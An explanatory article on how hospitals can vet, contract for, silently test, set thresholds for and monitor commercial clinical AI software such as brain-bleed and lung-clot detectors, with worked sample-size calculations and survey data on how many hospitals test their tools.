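The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and companies, has designed a model card for makers to fill in. Its *Applied Model Card Template* has fields for results on usefulness and efficacy, fairness, and safety. For each of these groups, the maker states its goal, the result and how to interpret it, and describes the test data and validation process. The goal is worth reading because it shows what the maker would have counted as failure. Aidoc completed the first card, and the example on CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page is Aidoc's card for software that flags bleeding in the brain.

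The card covers many of the same topics as the questions above, but makers write it themselves. CHAI says they share as much as they can without compromising their intellectual property, so the description of the test data could be one vague sentence. A card also can't give a hospital the right to test the product or refuse an update.

The ECLAIR guidelines (2021) are for radiology departments choosing a commercial product. Besides performance, they cover fit with existing systems, legal matters, cost and support, which a model card mostly leaves out. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (Rusanov, Ebert and colleagues, 2025) cites the ECLAIR advice that a hospital outside the US should check whether the FDA authorized the same version it is buying, because a maker may limit the version it sells in the US to satisfy the FDA.

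The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, issued guidance with CHAI on 17 September 2025, mainly about how a hospital should organize itself (Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*). *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) lists the Joint Commission's main requirements. Hospitals should set up a governance structure with a range of expertise, obtain validation and bias data from makers, test products on local data, monitor them and report safety events confidentially to independent bodies. The list includes no minimum accuracy or number of test patients, and Palmieri and colleagues note that the guidance leaves many details to hospitals.

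Hospitals should also ask whether the maker can do local validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. Having the maker do this saves the hospital work, but the maker benefits from a good result, so the hospital should withhold the correct answers until the maker has handed over the product's scores.

When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the guidance wasn't part of the accreditation requirements. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary program that certifies health care organizations but not individual products (Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). A certified hospital may therefore still use a product that works poorly.

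### What to put in the contract

Now that the government has repealed the 31 source attributes, Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals require them in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. A hospital can do the same with the answers to its own questions. It should attach them to the contract, have the maker guarantee their accuracy, and require the maker to correct any it learns are wrong. The maker can ask for confidentiality, but the hospital's clinicians and any outside auditor need access. If the product uses another company's foundation model, the maker should also have to pass on that company's notices of changes and known failures.

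The hospital needs enough notice of an update to rerun its test. Therapixel gives MammoScreen users two weeks, which may be too short. The maker should send notices to a shared mailbox, because an individual may be on leave or have left the hospital. The contract should also let the hospital postpone an update and return to the previous version if the new one does worse, except when the update fixes a dangerous fault.

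A hospital needs permission to test a product both before buying it and in the years afterwards. Rusanov and colleagues compared six makers of radiotherapy software and found that, in March 2023, only three offered trial licences and only one let customers install updates manually.

Some software licences have a clause that forbids customers from publishing test results without the seller's consent. A hospital should have this clause removed, or it may be unable to warn other hospitals or pool its results with theirs. Makers are reasonably concerned that a careless test could damage their reputation. Giving the maker 30 days to comment before publication, but no veto, would address most of that concern.

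The contract should also state whether the maker may train on the hospital's data. Such training would raise the question of patients' consent, and it would make those cases unsuitable for testing the product later.

Liability is usually the hardest part to negotiate. A maker's standard terms often cap its liability at about a year's fees and leave the clinician responsible for every decision. Suppose a hospital pays $80,000 a year, and a court awards a patient $3 million after the product and the radiologist both miss a bleed. With a cap of one year's fees, the hospital and its insurers would bear at least $2.92 million, even if a faulty update caused the product to miss the bleed.

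A fairer division would make the maker responsible for defects, false statements in its answers and updates it didn't announce. The hospital would be responsible for using the product outside its intended use or ignoring a warning. The liability cap needs to be high enough to matter, and the hospital should ask for proof of insurance, since a start-up that promises to pay may not have the money. The hospital also needs the right to end the contract without a penalty if the product fails its local test.

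Hospitals have a growing reason to care about these terms. Palmieri and colleagues expect courts to consider the Joint Commission's guidance when deciding what counts as reasonable care. A physician could then argue that the hospital had the duty to check the product. Small hospitals have little bargaining power, so they may do better by negotiating as a group or adopting the terms of a larger system.

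### Choosing cases and settling the correct answers

Suppose a hospital wants to test software that flags lung clots. The hospital does 20 suitable CT scans a day, and 2% of them show a clot.

The test should include every patient in the intended use over a set period, including those with blurred scans or metal implants and those scanned overnight. Klontzas and colleagues recommend data that are independent of the product's development and reflect the hospital's own patients and imaging protocols. Public datasets are a poor substitute because the maker may have trained on them, as Rusanov and colleagues warn.

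The hospital then needs a reference standard. Two radiologists could read each scan, with a third settling disagreements, and none of them should see the product's output. But at five minutes a scan, one radiologist would need almost 600 hours to read a year's scans. Most hospitals will have to use the original reports, corrected using later scans and diagnoses, and reread only some cases.

What a hospital can measure depends on which scans its radiologists reread. If they reread only the flagged scans, they learn the PPV but not the sensitivity, because they never look for missed clots. Rereading a random sample of the unflagged scans helps only a little, because few of them contain missed clots. If 21 of 6,151 unflagged scans show a clot, a sample of 1,000 will include only three or four of them on average. If radiologists reread only the scans where the product and the original report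 disagree, they won't find the clots that both missed, and the product will look better than it is.

### How many patients the test needs

The uncertainty in a measured sensitivity depends on the number of ill patients. A common approximation is

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²,

where S is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable error in either direction, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90% and an error of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 ill patients. Walston and colleagues give the same number. At a prevalence of 2%, the hospital has to include 139 / 0.02 = 6,950 patients to find them.

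| What the hospital wants to know | Ill patients needed | All patients | Time at 20 scans a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to within 10 points | 35 | 1,750 | 3 months |
| Sensitivity to within 5 points | 139 | 6,950 | Almost a year |
| The same, for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients | 139 in the subgroup | 69,500 | 9.5 years |

The last row assumes that the disease is as common in the subgroup as in everyone else. After nine years, the hospital would probably have a different version of the product and different scanners. One year's data would include about 14 ill patients in the subgroup, too few for a useful estimate.

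A single hospital can check a product's overall performance, but it often needs to pool data with others to check subgroups. Showing that performance differs between two subgroups takes even more patients. A study needs about 200 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 90% and 80%.

Hospitals can save time by searching their archives for 139 known clots from the past few years. They can add a random sample of other scans to measure specificity, then calculate the PPV from the true prevalence. The main drawback is that the search won't find clots that everyone missed, so the measured sensitivity will probably be too high.

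### Running the product silently

In a silent run, the product processes each new scan but staff don't see the results, so the results can't affect patients' care or the diagnoses that the hospital later uses as its reference standard.

The hospital should save the product's scores as well as its flags so it can compare thresholds. It should also check that every suitable scan reached the product. A scan that failed to upload should count as unflagged, because in real use the patient would get no flag.

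After almost a year, the hospital has 6,950 scans, of which 139 show a clot. The product flagged 118 of the 139, a sensitivity of 85%, with a plausible range of about 78% to 90%. The maker reported 92%, which is above that range, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The hospital should first check that it used the same version and threshold as the maker, defined a clot the same way and excluded the same kinds of scan. If these all match, the product probably does worse on this hospital's patients than the maker reported.

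Even if the maker's figure had fallen inside the range, the product could still have performed worse than claimed. With only 35 ill patients, the range would be about twice as wide, so a small hospital could easily miss a real drop in performance.

### Setting the threshold and deciding

The saved scores show what would have happened at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Clots flagged | Clots missed | False flags | PPV |
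|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 129 | 10 | 1,226 | 10% |
| Maker's default | 118 | 21 | 681 | 15% |
| Higher | 104 | 35 | 341 | 23% |

Moving from the default to the lower threshold would catch 11 more clots but add 545 false flags, or about 50 for each extra clot. Moving from the higher threshold to the default adds about 24 for each extra clot. A hospital that considers a missed clot as harmful as 30 false flags should therefore keep the default. Klontzas and colleagues suggest instead setting the lowest acceptable sensitivity or PPV first, then choosing a threshold that meets it. With either method, the hospital should confirm its choice on the next few months' patients.

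The hospital also has to ask how much the product adds to what staff already do. Suppose the radiologists found 132 of the 139 clots by themselves, and the product flagged four of the other seven. At the default threshold, a year of use would then bring at most four extra diagnoses and 681 false flags. Staff might also treat some of the other patients sooner, and the hospital can estimate how much sooner by comparing the time of each flag with the time of the radiologist's report.

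A hospital should write down its criteria for buying before anyone sees the results, because people who have spent a year on a project will be tempted to accept whatever it shows. Besides using the product everywhere or rejecting it, the hospital could leave out one scanner, limit alerts to the hours when reports are slowest, or ask the maker to fix a problem and repeat the test. A short live trial in one department should follow, because a silent run can't show how staff respond to alerts.

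### Watching for drift, and when to switch off

The number of flags is the easiest measure to monitor. At the default threshold the product flagged 11.5% of scans, so a hospital that does 600 scans a month should expect about 69 flags. Random variation alone would rarely take the count below 46 or above 92. A count outside that range suggests that something has changed, such as the scanner settings, the mix of patients or the software.

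When a disease is rare, a drop in sensitivity is hard to detect from flag counts. About 12 of the 600 patients have a clot. If sensitivity fell from 85% to 70%, the product would flag about two fewer patients a month, which nobody would notice among 69 flags. The hospital therefore also needs a running list of patients whose clots the product missed, drawn from final diagnoses. Over six months, that list would reach about 22 patients at 70% sensitivity, compared with 11 at 85%.

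After each update, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored scans, which it should never give to the maker. Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record which alerts staff overrode, which outputs they reversed and how long each review took. A rise in overrides could mean the product is getting worse or staff have stopped trusting it, so someone needs to look at a sample of the cases.

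The rules for switching the product off should exist before it goes live. Reasonable triggers include:

- scans or record fields have stopped reaching the product
- the maker has installed an update that the hospital hasn't tested
- the flag count has left its normal range and nobody can explain why within a few days
- sensitivity is clearly below the minimum the hospital set
- a patient has come to serious harm and the product may have contributed

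One named person on each shift should be able to switch off the AI product without waiting for a committee, and staff need to know how to work without it. At the hospital where Rusanov and colleagues tested radiotherapy software, a regulatory change made the chosen product temporarily unavailable. Staff switched to another maker's product and noticed that they had to make more corrections, and more serious ones. A substitute needs its own test, even if the hospital will use it for only a few weeks.

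### How many hospitals test their products

A study by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive tools. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the tools for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, as Healthcare Dive reports.

These figures are from 2023 and probably count only hospitals that tested all or most of their tools. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports very similar shares for such hospitals that year. Counting hospitals that tested only a few tools as well raises the shares to 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. Testing all or most tools had become more common by 2024.

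| Hospitals that use predictive tools, 2024 | Tested all or most for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Checked all or most after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Using the leading record system | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Using another record system | 52% | 45% | 49% |

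Few hospitals reported testing nothing, but 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested their tools for accuracy and 21% didn't know about bias.

The true level of testing is probably lower than these figures suggest. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited replied. The survey didn't define what counted as a test, so a quick check of 50 charts could qualify. It also asked about data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes if only another hospital in its group had tested the model. A test at one hospital may not show how well a model works at another, even in the same group. The accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied widely between nine hospitals in one network.

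The survey also covered tools inside the record system, including those for billing and scheduling, so we can learn little from it about software that reads scans. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports a newer survey, which found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images in 2025. The paper gives no figures on testing.

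Money and staff explain much of the gap between hospitals. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Palmieri and colleagues think a small community hospital may lack the expertise and resources to do its own bias audit and is more likely to trust the maker. In the Black Book survey, small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large systems. Nong's team suggested other reasons, including that hospitals lack financial incentives, underestimate the possible harm and believe nobody requires testing (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

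### Shared testing

Thousands of hospitals are now supposed to test the same products separately. Palmieri and colleagues compare this with how hospitals check physicians. A hospital relies on a state licensing agency instead of assessing each doctor's competence from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI.

CHAI has proposed a national network of private "assurance laboratories" to test makers' claims. The Biden administration supported the idea and the Trump administration opposes it. Opponents worry that a private coalition with many industry members could entrench the largest makers and act as an unofficial regulator. That concern has some basis, since companies make up 75% of CHAI's nearly 3,000 member organizations, according to its *Who we are*. But the membership figures don't show who would control the laboratories, and rules on funding and conflicts of interest would matter more.

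Others, including Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, and Keith Woeltje, doubt that the plan can work at all. The two compared its chances to those of a sandcastle in a hurricane (Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*). One difficulty is that a laboratory's result may not hold in a hospital with different scanners, patients or charting habits. A laboratory would be most useful for work that one hospital can't do, such as measuring accuracy in small subgroups. Each hospital would still have to check its own connections, flag rate and threshold.

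CHAI also runs a public registry of model cards, which 36 health systems backed when CHAI previewed it in June 2025. It could save a small hospital from writing to every maker, but the cards contain makers' descriptions of their own products. A registry of hospitals' local test results would be more useful, especially if it included the tests that products failed.

Hospitals may also get help from the government. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health care sector has asked the US health department for help with evaluating AI tools. In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift.

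Hospitals can also pool results without a national laboratory. Ten hospitals like the one in the example would scan 69,500 patients in a year, enough to measure sensitivity in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of those patients. They wouldn't need to exchange patient records, because each could report how many ill and well patients in each subgroup the product flagged and didn't flag. They would have to use the same product version, threshold and reference standard, and they should publish each hospital's results alongside the total, in case the product works much worse at one of them.

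Public hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria have done something similar. According to Rusanov and colleagues, a group there set up a committee to manage data collection and validation for the statewide introduction of a radiotherapy planning tool. Such a group could also negotiate contracts for its members, including the right to share their results.
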